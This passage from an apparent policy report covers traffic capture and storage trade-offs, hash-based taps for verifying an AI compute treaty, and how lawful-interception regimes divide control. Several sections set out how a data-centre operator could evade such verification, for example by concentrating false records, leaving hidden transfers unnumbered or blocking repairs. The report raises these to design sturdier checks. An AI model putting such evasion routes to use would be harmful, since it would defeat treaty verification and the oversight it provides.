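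Most monitors therefore keep only part of the traffic. The table estimates how much different methods would store in a day from one direction of a fully loaded 100 Gb/s link. A flow record is a short summary of a flow, the set of packets in one connection between two machines. The estimates are based on the Polish campus's averages and assumed sizes of 80 bytes for each stored header with its timestamp and 50 bytes for each flow record. The row for XNET, the filter that Papastergiou and colleagues built, uses the savings they measured.

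| What the monitor keeps | Storage per day | A question it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Every packet in full | 1,080 TB | None about the traffic on this link, unless it is encrypted |
| XNET's selection, with large flows cut short | 173–238 TB | What did the rest of a long transfer contain? |
| Headers only | About 99 TB | What did the machines send each other? |
| One packet in 100, in full | About 11 TB | Did these two machines exchange a short message? |
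| Flow records | About 0.8 TB | What did the connection carry, and when did each packet arrive? |

#### Dropping the payload

Keeping only packet headers saves more storage when packets are large. MAWI, an archive of traffic from a Japanese research network, kept at most 96 bytes of each packet in a 15-minute recording from July 2018. According to MAWI's *Traffic Trace Info*, this reduced about 350 GB of traffic to a 25 GB file. The packets averaged over 1,100 bytes, and the same limit would have saved almost nothing on a link full of very short packets.

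Encryption has made this loss easier to accept, because a monitor without the keys could not have read much of the payload anyway. But investigators cannot rebuild a stolen file from headers alone, and *Handling Large-Scale Network Flow Records* (2025) notes that forensic investigations, among other uses, still need full packets.

#### Sampling

A random sample of packets is good for estimating proportions. If 30% of the sampled packets are video, about 30% of all packets probably are too. But sampling is a poor way to find a particular connection. The average flow on the Polish campus had 78.5 packets, so a monitor that kept one packet in 100 would have a 55% chance of recording at least one packet from a flow of that length. Nearly half of the flows there had only one packet, and the monitor would miss 99% of those.

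CESNET, which runs the Czech national research network, published a year of sampled data on QUIC, a protocol that carries a growing share of web traffic. The records run from June 2024 to May 2025, were sampled at a rate of 1 in 100, and take up only 28.2 GB. CESNET does not specify whether it sampled packets or connections. It more likely sampled whole connections, because the records describe the sequence of packets within a connection, which would be hard to reconstruct from one packet in 100.

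To protect users, CESNET also left out their addresses, replaced the servers' addresses with codes, and rounded each connection's start time to the hour. Researchers can still use the data to study how QUIC spread over the year, but not to tell whether the same person contacted two particular servers or at what minute a connection began. CESNET lists the days on which its collection failed, including four in a row in December 2024, so researchers can exclude them.

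#### Flow records

Another way to save space is to summarize each connection. Kondys's *Network Development Kit (NDK)* describes how CESNET does this. A tap copies both directions of a line to a network card with a programmable chip, which timestamps the packets, reads their headers and can discard the payload. Software then groups the packets into flows. Each flow record contains the two addresses and port numbers, the protocol, the times of the first and last packets, and the number of packets and bytes.

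A flow record shows that one machine sent another a terabyte on Tuesday night, but not whether the data was a film or a stolen database. An investigator may not need to know the contents.

#### Cutting off large flows

XNET's rules are based on the observation that the most useful packets often come at the start of a connection, before encryption begins. It keeps everything sent to or from addresses that few machines on the network have contacted. For cloud services and moderately popular addresses it keeps the first 20 packets of each flow, and for the most popular websites it keeps 1% of packets at random. On the live link, these rules removed 78% to 84% of the traffic.

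To measure how the filter affected detection, Papastergiou and colleagues mixed 20 recordings of malware into 15 minutes of ordinary traffic from 800 machines. An intrusion detector raised 2,792 alerts on the full mixture. After XNET had removed 75% of the traffic, the detector raised 2,780 of them, or 99.6%. Random packet sampling with the same overall reduction in traffic preserved 1.2% of alerts, and random sampling of whole flows preserved 21%.

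Random sampling did so badly because many alerts depend on several packets from the same connection. An ordinary web connection opens with three packets, and a monitor that keeps each packet with a probability of 25% will keep all three only 1.6% of the time.

The test favoured XNET, though, because most of the malware contacted addresses that were new or rare on that network, and the filter keeps all such traffic. XNET lost all ten alerts that involved popular destinations. An attacker who knew the rules could send everything through a popular site.

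### CAIDA's one hour a month

The Center for Applied Internet Data Analysis (CAIDA), a research group in San Diego, has had to make most of these compromises in the traffic recordings it publishes. CAIDA recorded traffic on 10 Gb/s backbone links from April 2008 to January 2019, usually for one hour a month. It kept only the first 64 to 96 bytes of each packet because its disks could not keep up with more, and the 2008 recordings still lost a noticeable number of packets. From 2014 it continued to record every month but, because storage was limited, published only one recording per quarter.

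Upgrades to faster links later made CAIDA's monitors unusable. The monitor between San Jose and Los Angeles used two computers, one for each direction. According to CAIDA's *Passive Monitor*, they dropped less than 1% of packets in a test at full load. They were too slow to produce complete flow records at that speed, so CAIDA estimated them. In September 2014 the carrier upgraded the route to 100 Gb/s, which the capture hardware could not tap.

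CAIDA lost its last backbone monitor in January 2019 because of further upgrades. Claffy, Huffaker and colleagues report in *ILANDS* that requests for the data fell as the recordings became stale.

CAIDA installed a 100 Gb/s monitor in Los Angeles in October 2023 and began monthly one-hour recordings of a link to San Jose in April 2024. It had lost the same route almost ten years earlier. CAIDA made eight recordings before the carrier upgraded the link to 400 Gb/s at the end of the year, again making it too fast for CAIDA's monitor. Since January 2025 CAIDA has recorded a 100 Gb/s link between Los Angeles and Dallas instead.

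#### What fits in two terabytes

*Seeking Beta Users for 100 GB link Anonymized Passive Traces* (CAIDA, 2024) puts an hour's recording at about 1 TB in each direction. *New Developments in 100 GB Anonymized Passive Traces* (Yulaeva, 2025) puts the full hour at only about 600 GB. That is close to 720 times the size of the five-second sample CAIDA also publishes, so the lower figure may refer to compressed files.

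CAIDA publishes the packet rate and average load of each recording, but both can be roughly estimated from the file sizes. If each stored header takes 80 bytes, a 1 TB file holds 12.5 billion packets, or about 3.5 million per second. If the packets were as long as those on the Polish campus, the link was carrying about 24 Gb/s each way, around a quarter of its capacity. Recording full packets in both directions would then have taken about 22 TB an hour, compared with 2 TB for the headers alone.

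CAIDA's earlier hardware plan, *Acquire and Deploy 100GB packet capture monitor*, lists eight 1.6 TB drives for captured data. Full packets from one direction of a 100 Gb/s link running at capacity would fill them in 17 minutes, but the same drives could hold about six hours of headers at the rate CAIDA later recorded.

Recording one hour a month covers 0.14% of the time. This is enough to show how packet sizes or the mix of protocols change from year to year, but it misses any attack outside that hour.

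#### Addresses that no longer match anything

CAIDA also replaces every IP address with a false one. According to CAIDA's *Anonymized Two-Way Traffic Packet Header Traces*, the method preserves prefixes, so two addresses from the same network still look related. The anonymization key changes every year, so researchers cannot follow an address from December into January.

This protection hindered CAIDA's own analysis. Mok, Jones and colleagues, in *Data and analysis on CAIDA's 100G packet traces*, wanted to know which companies and countries the traffic came from, but the false addresses did not match any list of network owners or locations. They plan to publish matching tables that use the false addresses. Claffy and colleagues note that linking addresses to network owners needs the operator's approval. Researchers therefore have a detailed record of the traffic but cannot tell whose networks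 it came from without going back to the company that owns the link.

### Measured at up to 400 Gb/s

Newer monitors can handle much faster links, and some have published loss figures. The results depend heavily on the traffic used to test them.

| System | Hardware | Test traffic | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNET | Ordinary servers with 100 Gb/s network cards | Live academic traffic, peaking at 87 Gb/s | No unplanned packet loss |
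| FETA probe | A programmable chip on a 400 Gb/s card | Artificial traffic modelled on a European research network | 0.01% of packets |
| FlowLog | A programmable switch fed by optical splitters | Live data-centre traffic at about 400 Gb/s | About 10% of flows not detected |
| Two-stage data acquisition system | A chip that merges three 100 Gb/s streams into one 400 Gb/s link | Artificial packets of 8 kB | None in 610 million packets |

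The FETA project's probes turn packets into flow records. Its *Results and deployment* compares the same probe with and without an on-chip table that tracks connections. The probe dropped 73 million of 1.42 billion packets (5.17%) without the table and about 89,000 with it. A version for two 100 Gb/s links has run on the Czech research network, but FETA has tested the 400 Gb/s version only in the laboratory.

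The perfect score in the table's last row came from an easier test. *A Scalable Two-Stage Back-End Architecture for 400GbE Data Acquisition Systems* (2026) reports on 5 TB of data, which is just over two minutes of traffic at 300 Gb/s. The packets were also about nine times longer than those on the Polish campus, so the equipment had about a ninth as many to handle. In XNET's laboratory tests with short, 64-byte packets, the traffic generator itself could not exceed 40 Gb/s, although that was already 83 million packets per second.

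*FlowLog* (Chen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of the four to a treaty tap. It used eight optical splitters to copy traffic leaving a data centre owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and ran for six months. A switch uses a small table of shared counters to estimate how many bytes each flow carries, and sends a list of flows to other computers for analysis. At about 400 Gb/s of input, the list took up 1.36 Gb/s, about 0.3% of the traffic, and the analysis kept 154 virtual processors busy.

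ByteDance uses such figures to plan capacity and find faults. Detecting 90% of flows is enough for that, particularly since large flows are the easiest to detect, but a verifier could not accept missing the other 10%.

### Hashing a data centre's edge

Cankaya estimated that a chatbot site with 200,000 GPUs would send out 600 Gb/s of traffic, which is 75 gigabytes per second, or 6.48 petabytes a day. The volume of hashes depends on how much data each hash covers. The table assumes 32 bytes per hash. It also shows how much traffic the secure cluster would have to reproduce for 3,200 challenges, the number in Cankaya and colleagues' example.

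| Data behind each hash | Hashes per day | Traffic to reproduce for 3,200 challenges |
|---|---|---|
| One 250-byte message | 829 TB | 0.8 MB |
| One 1,500-byte packet | 138 TB | 4.8 MB |
| 150 messages of 250 bytes | 5.5 TB | 120 MB |
| One 1 MB record | 207 GB | 3.2 GB |

Such calculations usually assume full-sized packets of 1,500 bytes, which is too optimistic for a chatbot that sends 250-byte messages. Hashing each message separately would produce six times as much hash data, but hashing messages in bundles avoids this increase. At 207 GB a day, a verifier could store a year of hashes in about 76 TB.

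Larger records also make scattered cheating easier to catch. If one message in a million is false and every message has its own hash, 3,200 challenges will almost certainly miss all the false ones. A 1 MB record holds about 4,000 messages, so about 0.4% of records would contain a false message, and the same number of challenges would almost certainly find one. However, the operator could defeat this by packing its false messages into a few records, and checking whole records would require the cluster to rerun 4,000 times as many tokens.

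#### Keeping the originals

Even with small hashes, the operator has to keep all 6.48 petabytes a day for as long as the verifier may issue challenges. Thirty days would come to 194 petabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, the drives would cost about $3.9 million. That is over four times Cankaya's estimate for the chips and transceivers in the taps, but only 0.04% of what Colossus 1 cost.

In the cautious version of Cankaya's estimate, which assumes 100 times as much traffic, storing a month of originals would cost nearly $390 million. The taps would still cost $885,000, because that figure already allows for the extra traffic. The parties could shorten the period for challenges to save storage, but the verifier would then have less time to follow up a suspicion.

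Chatbot operators could also save space by storing only each token's number in the model's vocabulary. At four bytes per token, this would take about 104 TB a day. But the hash covers the message as the server sent it, so an honest record would look false if the operator got even one character wrong when rebuilding the formatting, including any timestamps or identifiers.

#### Counting what the tap loses

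Packet loss affects hashes far more than flow records. FETA's probe lost 0.0063% of packets in its better test, which hardly changes a byte count. But a 1 MB record contains 667 packets of 1,500 bytes, and its hash will not match if the tap misses even one. If losses were independent, about 4% of correct records would fail at FETA's loss rate. An overloaded device tends to lose packets in bursts, which would affect fewer records, but an operator would still face regular false accusations.

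A gateway that forwards only packets it has already hashed avoids most of this, because a packet it drops never leaves the building. The sender retransmits the packet, and the gateway hashes the new copy. The hashing rules would have to cover packets that cross the gateway twice, which happens when the network outside loses the first copy. A tap fed by a splitter is more exposed, because it can miss its copy of a packet while the original travels on.

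The parties should therefore agree on a maximum loss rate and on how to measure it. The two-stage system's designers knew that it had lost no packets because the sender had numbered each one. An AI operator could also number its packets. This would reveal accidental losses but not cheating, because the operator could leave a hidden transfer unnumbered.

Traffic from outsiders gives a more independent check. CAIDA (2026) and researchers in Dresden used other organizations' scans of the internet to test a monitor that records unsolicited traffic, and the method could uncover configuration errors. Test requests that a verifier might send to a public chatbot would serve the same purpose and would also show how often honest records fail.

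#### Choosing the record before the question

Mok and colleagues could ask the network's owner for help when the false addresses hindered their work. A verifier could not count on such help from an operator it suspects, so before recording starts, the parties need to decide which questions they must be able to answer from the record.

The gateway design's hashes leave out packet headers, so no later challenge can establish where a packet went. A thousand answers sent to one foreign laboratory could produce the same hashes as a thousand answers sent to different customers. Flow records would show the difference and take up little space, but they would also give the verifier a list of the operator's customers. The operator could instead keep the flow records and give the verifier only their hashes. The secure cluster could then check destinations without revealing them.

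#### Taps that keep up with the link

CAIDA lost access to the same route twice because its carrier could upgrade whenever it liked. That was reasonable for a guest on a commercial network, but under a treaty the same freedom would give the operator an easy and innocent-looking way to get rid of a tap. A rule against connecting new chips before their tap has passed a test could also cover faster links, but inspecting each new device might take months while the operator paid for idle equipment.

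At the edge, the operator could add links instead of making existing ones faster. Each extra 100 Gb/s link would need only another gateway of a type that both sides had already inspected. Adding links would use more fibre and ports than moving to 400 Gb/s, but the parties would avoid a new inspection every time traffic grows.

Inside the data centre, the operator has less choice of link speed, because it depends on the chips and switches that manufacturers sell. A tap for the next generation of hardware would have to be ready when that hardware ships, so its designers would need the specifications well before then.

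## Who controls the tap and why operators cooperate or resist

CAIDA could record traffic on a backbone link only while the carrier that owned the link was willing. Police and intelligence agencies have legal authority to intercept traffic, but in many countries they still depend on someone else to start the copying. That party can refuse an unlawful request, but it can also delay an urgent one or warn the target.

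### Four ways to start an interception

CALEA lets the American government decide how many interceptions a carrier's network must be able to handle, but does not let it start one itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Notices of capacity requirements*, the Attorney General announces how many simultaneous interceptions agencies may need, and carriers must provide for that number. Section 105 of the Act requires a court order or other lawful authorization for any interception inside a carrier's switching premises. One of the carrier's own employees must also take an active step to start the interception, so the police cannot activate a tap in the switch from their own office.

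The FCC's *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control* (2021) requires each carrier to appoint a senior officer or employee to ensure that staff intercept communications only with both legal authorization and the carrier's approval. Carriers must also keep a record of each interception, so the law enforcement agency is never the only organization that knows about it. In its 2006 order, the FCC required broadband companies to meet these security rules about six months before they had to be able to intercept communications.

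A small carrier may go years without an order, and keeping trained staff on call for one is expensive. The FCC therefore allowed carriers to use a trusted third party, a contractor that handles interceptions for several carriers. The contractor typically reviews the order, sets up the interception remotely and delivers the results. It has more practice than a small carrier at spotting defective orders, but it also learns about investigations on many networks, so a dishonest employee there could do more damage.

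Under Russia's system, called SORM, the security service intercepts communications without going through the operator. The European Court of Human Rights' *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) describes how this worked on mobile networks. Operators had to install equipment that the security service, the FSB, controlled from a remote terminal. An interception had to begin within 30 seconds of a command. The equipment had to hide the data from the operator's staff and was not allowed to log whom the FSB was intercepting.

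Russian law required agencies to get a court's permission for interception, but not to show it to the operator. In 2008 the Moscow City Council discussed a proposal to make them show it when they asked for subscribers' details. The proposal failed after FSB and Interior Ministry officials replied that court decisions authorizing interception were classified, so operators could not see them. The European Court of Human Rights found that a system of direct access was "particularly prone to abuse". The ban on logs made this worse, because supervisors had no records to check for interceptions that no judge had approved.

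In Sweden, a separate inspectorate controls the tap, rather than the operator or the signals intelligence agency, FRA. The government bill *Signalspaning i försvarsunderrättelseverksamhet* (Regeringen, 2026) describes the arrangement. Companies that own cables crossing the border must bring the traffic to handover points, where the inspectorate controls the bearers and connects FRA only to those that FRA's permit covers. A special court issues the permits, which last up to six months and can be renewed. A lawyer or judge who represents the interests of individuals in general attends the hearings and can see the case file, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021).

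| Arrangement | Who can start the copying | Who else knows about it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| American carrier | The carrier's employee, with a legal order | The agency and usually a court | The carrier delays, or its staff talk |
| Trusted third party | The contractor, on the carrier's behalf | The carrier, the agency and usually a court | One contractor knows about many investigations |
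| SORM | The agency, from its own terminal | Possibly nobody | The agency skips the court |
| Sweden | The inspectorate, under a court permit | FRA and the court | The inspectorate is unavailable, or has to review its own work |

The original Swedish law of 2008 gave FRA access to all the signals at the handover points, although the agency had no right to read them all. After a political agreement that autumn, the government moved control to the inspectorate, partly to limit FRA's technical access to relevant traffic. Limiting access in this way is a stronger safeguard than forbidding an agency to look at traffic already on its own equipment.

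The inspectorate both gives FRA access and supervises FRA, and the European Court of Human Rights listed this dual role among the system's shortcomings. When a citizen complained about an interception, the inspectorate judged a process in which it had taken part, and it gave no reasons for its findings. Since January 2025 a separate decision-making body within the inspectorate has handled these complaints, and it must give reasons.

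The 2026 bill would suspend much of the arrangement in wartime. FRA would control the bearers, one of its own officials would issue the permits, and the inspectorate would carry out its checks only after the danger had passed. The Swedish government argued that the small inspectorate might not connect bearers quickly enough during an attack, and that enlarging it would expose secret work to more people. The Swedish Bar Association objected that nobody had analysed how to make the later checks effective.

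### Why operators usually comply

Most operators cooperate because the law requires it. A company may still fear that its customers will sue if an order turns out to be unlawful, and governments have granted companies immunity from such lawsuits to remove that fear.

The 2008 US law that created section 702 also dealt with lawsuits against companies that had helped the NSA without court orders after the September 2001 attacks. One of these suits was over AT&T's San Francisco site. Judges had to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified, with enough evidence, that the company had been assured in writing that the president had authorized the surveillance and that it was lawful. They did not have to decide whether it was in fact lawful. A federal court dismissed dozens of suits on this basis in 2009. The law also protects companies that obey section 702 orders, requires the government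 to pay them for their help, and lets them challenge an order in the surveillance court.

Supporters of immunity argued that a company cannot investigate a secret programme and should not be punished for trusting its government in an emergency. They also argued that without immunity, companies might hesitate over lawful requests too. Opponents replied that the risk of being sued makes a company's lawyers read requests carefully. Qwest refused to give the government access to customers' phone records without legal process, according to a lawyer for its former chief executive. Under the 2008 law, companies that had agreed to such requests were no worse off in court than a company that had refused.

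A company has a reason to check that a court order is valid if its legal immunity depends on that, but it has a reason not to ask many questions if relying on an official's assurance is enough to protect it.

Keeping customers' trust gives operators a reason to resist, at least if they advertise privacy. Many of these companies publish transparency reports that count the government requests they receive, but secrecy rules limit what the reports can reveal. American companies can give the number of national security orders only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, and a British operator needs a minister's permission even to reveal that it has received a technical capability notice. The counts are also a poor measure of how many people are affected, because one notice can affect every user of a service.

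A company that runs backbone cables has less to gain from resisting. Few people know its name, and users cannot easily choose another route for their messages.

### DE-CIX and the right to object

DE-CIX runs a large internet exchange in Frankfurt, where hundreds of networks pass traffic to one another. Germany's Interior Ministry ordered it to give copies of its traffic to the BND, the country's foreign intelligence service. DE-CIX went to court, arguing that the surveillance went beyond what the law allowed and also took in messages between people inside Germany.

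The Federal Administrative Court dismissed the suit in May 2018. It held that the ministry could require the exchange to help, and that DE-CIX could not rely on its customers' right to confidential communications. The government, not the exchange, was responsible for making sure the surveillance was lawful.

This relieves the operator of blame, but leaves a gap in who can challenge the copying. DE-CIX knew about it but could not invoke the right that the copying might violate, and the people who had that right did not know whether the BND had copied their messages. In 2020 journalists and a press freedom group won a case in the Federal Constitutional Court against the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad. That case concerned different powers, but it showed that people outside the network business could sometimes succeed.

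### Apple and the British notice

Apple's dispute with Britain is about maintaining the ability to intercept data, not about a particular interception. *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that a technical capability notice requires an operator to be able to carry out warrants, which can include removing encryption the operator has applied. Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud storage, keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the data even with a warrant.

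In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Britain had served Apple with such a notice, covering users worldwide. Apple withdrew the setting in Britain and challenged the order. British users who had not already turned it on still cannot.

A judgment from the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), the court that hears complaints about British surveillance powers, describes what followed. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. The new order covers only British users, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026).

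On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice, and rejected the government's argument that doing so would damage national security. Keenan and Basri describe this as the first time a British court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance-related order against the government's wishes. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. It expects to hear that question, along with a related claim by privacy groups, in the first half of 2027.

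The government argues that such decisions should be made by elected ministers and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". A spokesperson added that the government never has direct access to a company's systems (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). A requirement to keep data readable is less intrusive than direct access, but it affects the security of many people who will never be the subject of a warrant, and secrecy made it hard for them to find out why they had lost a feature.

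British secrecy requirements also limited what Apple could tell American legislators. Two members of Congress told the Investigatory Powers Tribunal that Britain had allowed the company to brief the vice-president and the attorney general, but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

### The case for and against a gatekeeper

In *Zakharov*, the European Court of Human Rights called the duty to show an authorization to the operator one of the important safeguards against abuse. An official without an authorization must then forge one or persuade someone at the operator to break the rules. Inspectors can also compare the operator's records with the agency's. The DE-CIX and Apple disputes both began with companies that knew what the government wanted. Under SORM, an operator would know that the equipment existed, but not how the agency was using it.

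However, the operator learns who is under investigation, which is dangerous if the target has a friend on its staff. It can also use legal procedure to gain time, even if its objections are weak. Sweden's government considered it plainly inappropriate to let operators carry out FRA's permits. An operator's resistance also depends on its commercial interests, which may have little to do with whether an order is lawful. Apple had a reputation for privacy to protect, while a carrier that wants government contracts may prefer not to object.

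Operators are probably more useful for recording interceptions than for judging whether they are justified. They seldom see the evidence behind an order and may have no right to contest it on their customers' behalf. But if they keep good records, a court or inspectorate might discover an interception that nobody authorized.

### Dividing control of a treaty tap

An AI operator cannot be the only gatekeeper under a treaty, because it would be authorising its own inspection. But a foreign verifier with SORM-style access would be a serious threat to the operator's secrets. On a 100 Gb/s link between storage and chips, the verifier could copy a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds as the chips loaded it, and without a log the operator might never know.

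Treaty taps run all the time, so nobody needs to order each interception. The parties have to divide up several other decisions instead:

| Decision | Operator's role | Verifier's role | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to hash traffic | None | None | Hashing continues |
| Which records to check at random | Supplies part of a random number | Supplies the other part | A refusal by the operator counts as a failed check |
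| Whether to check a particular record | May object | Makes the request | An independent panel decides |
| Whether to change a tap's settings | Must agree | Must agree | The old settings stay in place |
| When to reconnect after a fault | Switches to an inspected spare | Confirms that the spare is working | Traffic stays blocked until an independent engineer decides |

The random choices could use the same kind of coin-flip protocol as the gateway, so that neither side could steer the checks towards honest records or towards secrets. The operator must not be able to veto the result, or it could refuse whenever a false record came up.

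#### Two keys

Dual control, where both parties must approve an action, suits changes to a tap's settings because neither side can then secretly switch off the tap or turn it into a recorder. The operator's copy of the tap's output would help it notice if the verifier tried to get around this rule.

The weakness is that each side can block changes the other side wants. If engineers found a flaw that let traffic pass without being hashed, an operator that wanted to cheat would refuse the repair. The verifier could also do harm by rejecting a routine update that the operator needed for a new network switch.

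An action that needed both parties could also be delayed simply because one was unreachable. If each were unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the other, the action would have to wait 9.75% of the time. If a neutral body held a third key and any two keys were enough, the figure would fall to about 0.7%. In a political crisis the absences would not be independent, so the advantage would be smaller.

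#### A neutral key-holder

A third key, held by a neutral body as in Sweden, would resolve most deadlocks, but it would also give that body the deciding vote in every dispute. If the neutral body sided with the verifier, the two could change a tap against the operator's will. Some actions, such as sending readable traffic out of the building, should therefore remain impossible whatever the vote.

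Sweden could set up its inspectorate more easily because it belongs to the same state as FRA and takes its permits from a national court. Rival governments would have to agree on who staffs a neutral body and who can dismiss them, and pay for enough staff to answer requests at short notice. The Swedish inspectorate carried out 33 reviews in 2024, seven of them at FRA, according to Riksdagen's *Integritetsskydd vid signalspaning i försvarsunderrättelseverksamhet*, a parliamentary committee report. That pace might suit periodic reviews of an agency, but not the repair of a blocked data centre.

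The Swedish disputes suggest two further rules. The body that holds the third key should not hear complaints about how it used the key, and the treaty should specify what happens to the key in a crisis. Sweden's wartime bill would give control to the agency that normally needs permission, which at least one side of a treaty would not accept. It would be safer to keep the last agreed settings, leaving hashing on and allowing no new directed checks until the neutral body could work again.

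Small AI operators might also hire a trusted third party to maintain their taps. Both governments would have to approve the contractor, because an operator with sole power to choose and dismiss it would have too much influence over it.

#### Giving AI operators a reason to cooperate

Because companies own most of the machines, each government that signs a treaty would need a national law requiring its operators to accept taps and answer challenges. That law should protect operators from customer lawsuits when they follow the agreed procedure, for example by keeping conversations longer than a contract allows. It should not protect an operator that supplies false records, even if a minister has assured the company that doing so is legal.

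Operators should also be able to object without switching off the tap. Given the DE-CIX case, it would be sensible to give them an explicit right to challenge requests that expose their own secrets. A representative like the one in the Swedish court could speak for their customers, who will not know which conversations a verifier wants to check.

The Apple dispute suggests that a company's home government can be an unreliable source of support. American pressure seems to have won a concession in 2025, but by October British officials were telling the *Financial Times* that Washington had stopped pressing them. A verifier could face a similar problem if an operator's government supported inspections one year and resisted them the next.

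Limiting the British demand to British users may have made it easier for the US government to accept. A treaty tap could not exempt a group of users this way. If it exempted government customers, an operator could label a forbidden job as government work.

Treaty taps would need little of the secrecy in the Apple case. Operators could publish the number of directed checks each year, so their customers could see whether a verifier was requesting unusually many. The treaty could follow the model of CALEA's capacity notices and fix the maximum number of checks in advance, so that operators could install enough computers in the secure cluster to handle them.

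#### Who pays when the tap stops the network

A gateway that blocks traffic when its hashing fails will sometimes stop legitimate work. If a site costs $9.3 billion, as Colossus 1 did, and its owner spreads that cost over five years, a day without useful work wastes about $5.1 million, before counting lost sales. By Cankaya's estimate, one such day could cost several times more than the chips and transceivers in all the site's taps.

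Each side could pay for failures of the equipment it supplied, which would give both a reason to supply reliable parts. In the gateway design, the verifier would be responsible for the processor that computes the hashes, and the operator for the re-timing device on the fibre. But the operator controls the building's power and cooling, so it could damage the processor and leave the verifier to pay. The verifier might also accept paying for failures as a cheap way to disrupt a competitor.

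A fund paid for by both governments would avoid some of these arguments. It would compensate operators for an agreed number of hours of failure each year, regardless of fault, and failures beyond that number would trigger an investigation. Operators would need to be paid quickly, and talks over reimbursement can be slow, as the FBI found with CALEA.

Spare gateways would probably save more money than any compensation rule. If one gateway serves 4,000 of a site's 200,000 chips, its failure wastes about $4,200 an hour on the same assumptions. One programmable chip and its transceivers would cost about $5,900, based on Cankaya's figures. A finished gateway has many more parts, but even at ten times that price, a spare would pay for itself after preventing 14 hours of downtime.

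## Traffic that interception misses

Even with a working tap and a willing operator, an agency misses some of the traffic it may lawfully collect. Some services fall outside the interception law, and users encrypt some of what they send. Traffic may also go through an operator in another country or take a path with no capture point. Agencies notice some of these gaps much more easily than others.

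| Gap | What the agency receives | Whether the agency notices |
|---|---|---|
| The law leaves out the service | At most, what the internet provider can see of the connection | Usually, once it knows which service the target uses |
| The user or a third party encrypts the content | Metadata and unreadable content | Yes |
| Another country's operator handles the traffic | Often only encrypted packets on their way abroad | Usually, because the phone still connects to a local antenna |
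| The path has no capture point | Nothing | Often not |

Researchers have also published weaknesses in wiretap equipment that could leave a recording incomplete even when the traffic reaches the tap.

### Services outside the law

CALEA makes telecommunications carriers build capture points, but it excludes information services. The U.S. Code defines these as services that let customers create, store, process or retrieve information over a telecommunications network, including electronic messaging. A firm that runs both a telephone network and a messaging app therefore only has to make the telephone network tappable. Police can still get a court order for the app's messages, but the firm may have no equipment to carry it out.

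This exclusion mattered less in 1994, when most people reached each other by telephone. Apps now carry about 97% of mobile messages and ordinary texts carry the rest, according to the European Commission's *Roadmap for lawful and effective access to data for law enforcement* (2025). CALEA's extension to broadband lets police copy the packets on a suspect's internet connection, but it does not cover the app companies.

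CALEA also excludes private networks, such as a company's internal network, and equipment that only connects carriers to one another. The network inside an AI data centre would probably be exempt too.

Some European countries give messaging apps the same interception duties as telephone companies, while others do not. Extending the duties to more companies would narrow this gap in coverage, but such proposals meet strong opposition. Canada's Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, contains new requirements for surveillance capabilities. *Open letter from European civil society organisations on encryption and privacy threats* (Kolaja and Maheshwari, 2026) urged European officials to press Canada to remove these requirements before its Senate finished considering the bill.

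### Content that the carrier cannot read

Under CALEA, a carrier has to decrypt a message only if the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the carrier can deliver the message only in unreadable form.

Encryption now often prevents American investigators from reading what they intercept. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, judges authorized 1,735 wiretaps, and investigators encountered encryption in 525 of them (296 federal and 229 state). They could not read the encrypted messages in 486 of those 525 cases, or 93%.

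The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) pointed out that investigators had met encryption in only 13 wiretaps in 2015. That was 0.3% of the wiretaps judges authorized that year, compared with 30% in 2025. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 608 wiretaps with encryption in 2024, more than in 2025, but there were also many more wiretaps in 2024, and the share with encryption was lower, at just over a quarter.

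These figures leave out a lot:

- **Missing reports.** Prosecutors sent no data for 329 of the 1,735 wiretaps. Without those, the share that met encryption rises to 37%. The count also omits wiretaps whose reports failed the office's quality checks.
- **Foreign intelligence.** The report does not cover interceptions under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.
- **Orders that nobody sought.** Police who expect to get only unreadable messages may not apply for a wiretap at all.
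- **How much was unreadable.** A wiretap with hundreds of clear phone calls and one encrypted chat counts the same as a wiretap with nothing readable.

The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder says prosecutors and judges have criticized the report's forms for overlapping categories and late or missing answers, but it also describes the report as the only regular published count.

The count may understate the effect of encryption, since police can fairly argue that it misses investigations that never got as far as a wiretap. It may also overstate the effect, because an investigation can succeed even if some chats are unreadable. The wiretaps that ended in 2025 led to 5,633 arrests by the end of the year, 3% more than the year before, even though the number of wiretaps had fallen by 24%. Authorized wiretaps have fallen by 58% since 2015, and encryption may be one reason, but the report partly attributes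 the latest fall to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog of cases in 2024.

### Calls that another country handles

When a Dutch traveller makes a call in Germany, the phone connects to a German antenna. With home routing, the German network passes the call to the traveller's Dutch operator, which processes it as if the phone were in the Netherlands. The German operator carries the packets but cannot read them if the Dutch operator has added its own encryption.

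German police can serve an order on the German operator, which has no key. The Dutch operator has the key, but a German order does not bind it. Europol, the EU's police agency, warned in 2024 that foreign operators could not deliver a visitor's communications to local police while this encryption was on, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol Warns Home Routing* reported.

This problem should be easier to solve than end-to-end encryption, because a regulated telephone company can read the calls. The German operator could require its partners, in their roaming contracts, to switch off the extra encryption. That would keep the suspect's name inside Germany, but travellers' calls would have less protection on their way to the home network. Alternatively, the Dutch operator could intercept the calls at Germany's request. The encryption would stay on, but the German police would have to tell another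 country whom they were investigating, and a slow procedure might take longer than the traveller's visit.

EU countries already have a procedure for such requests, the European Investigation Order. The Commission plans to propose improvements by 2027, but the order does not cover operators in countries that do not take part.

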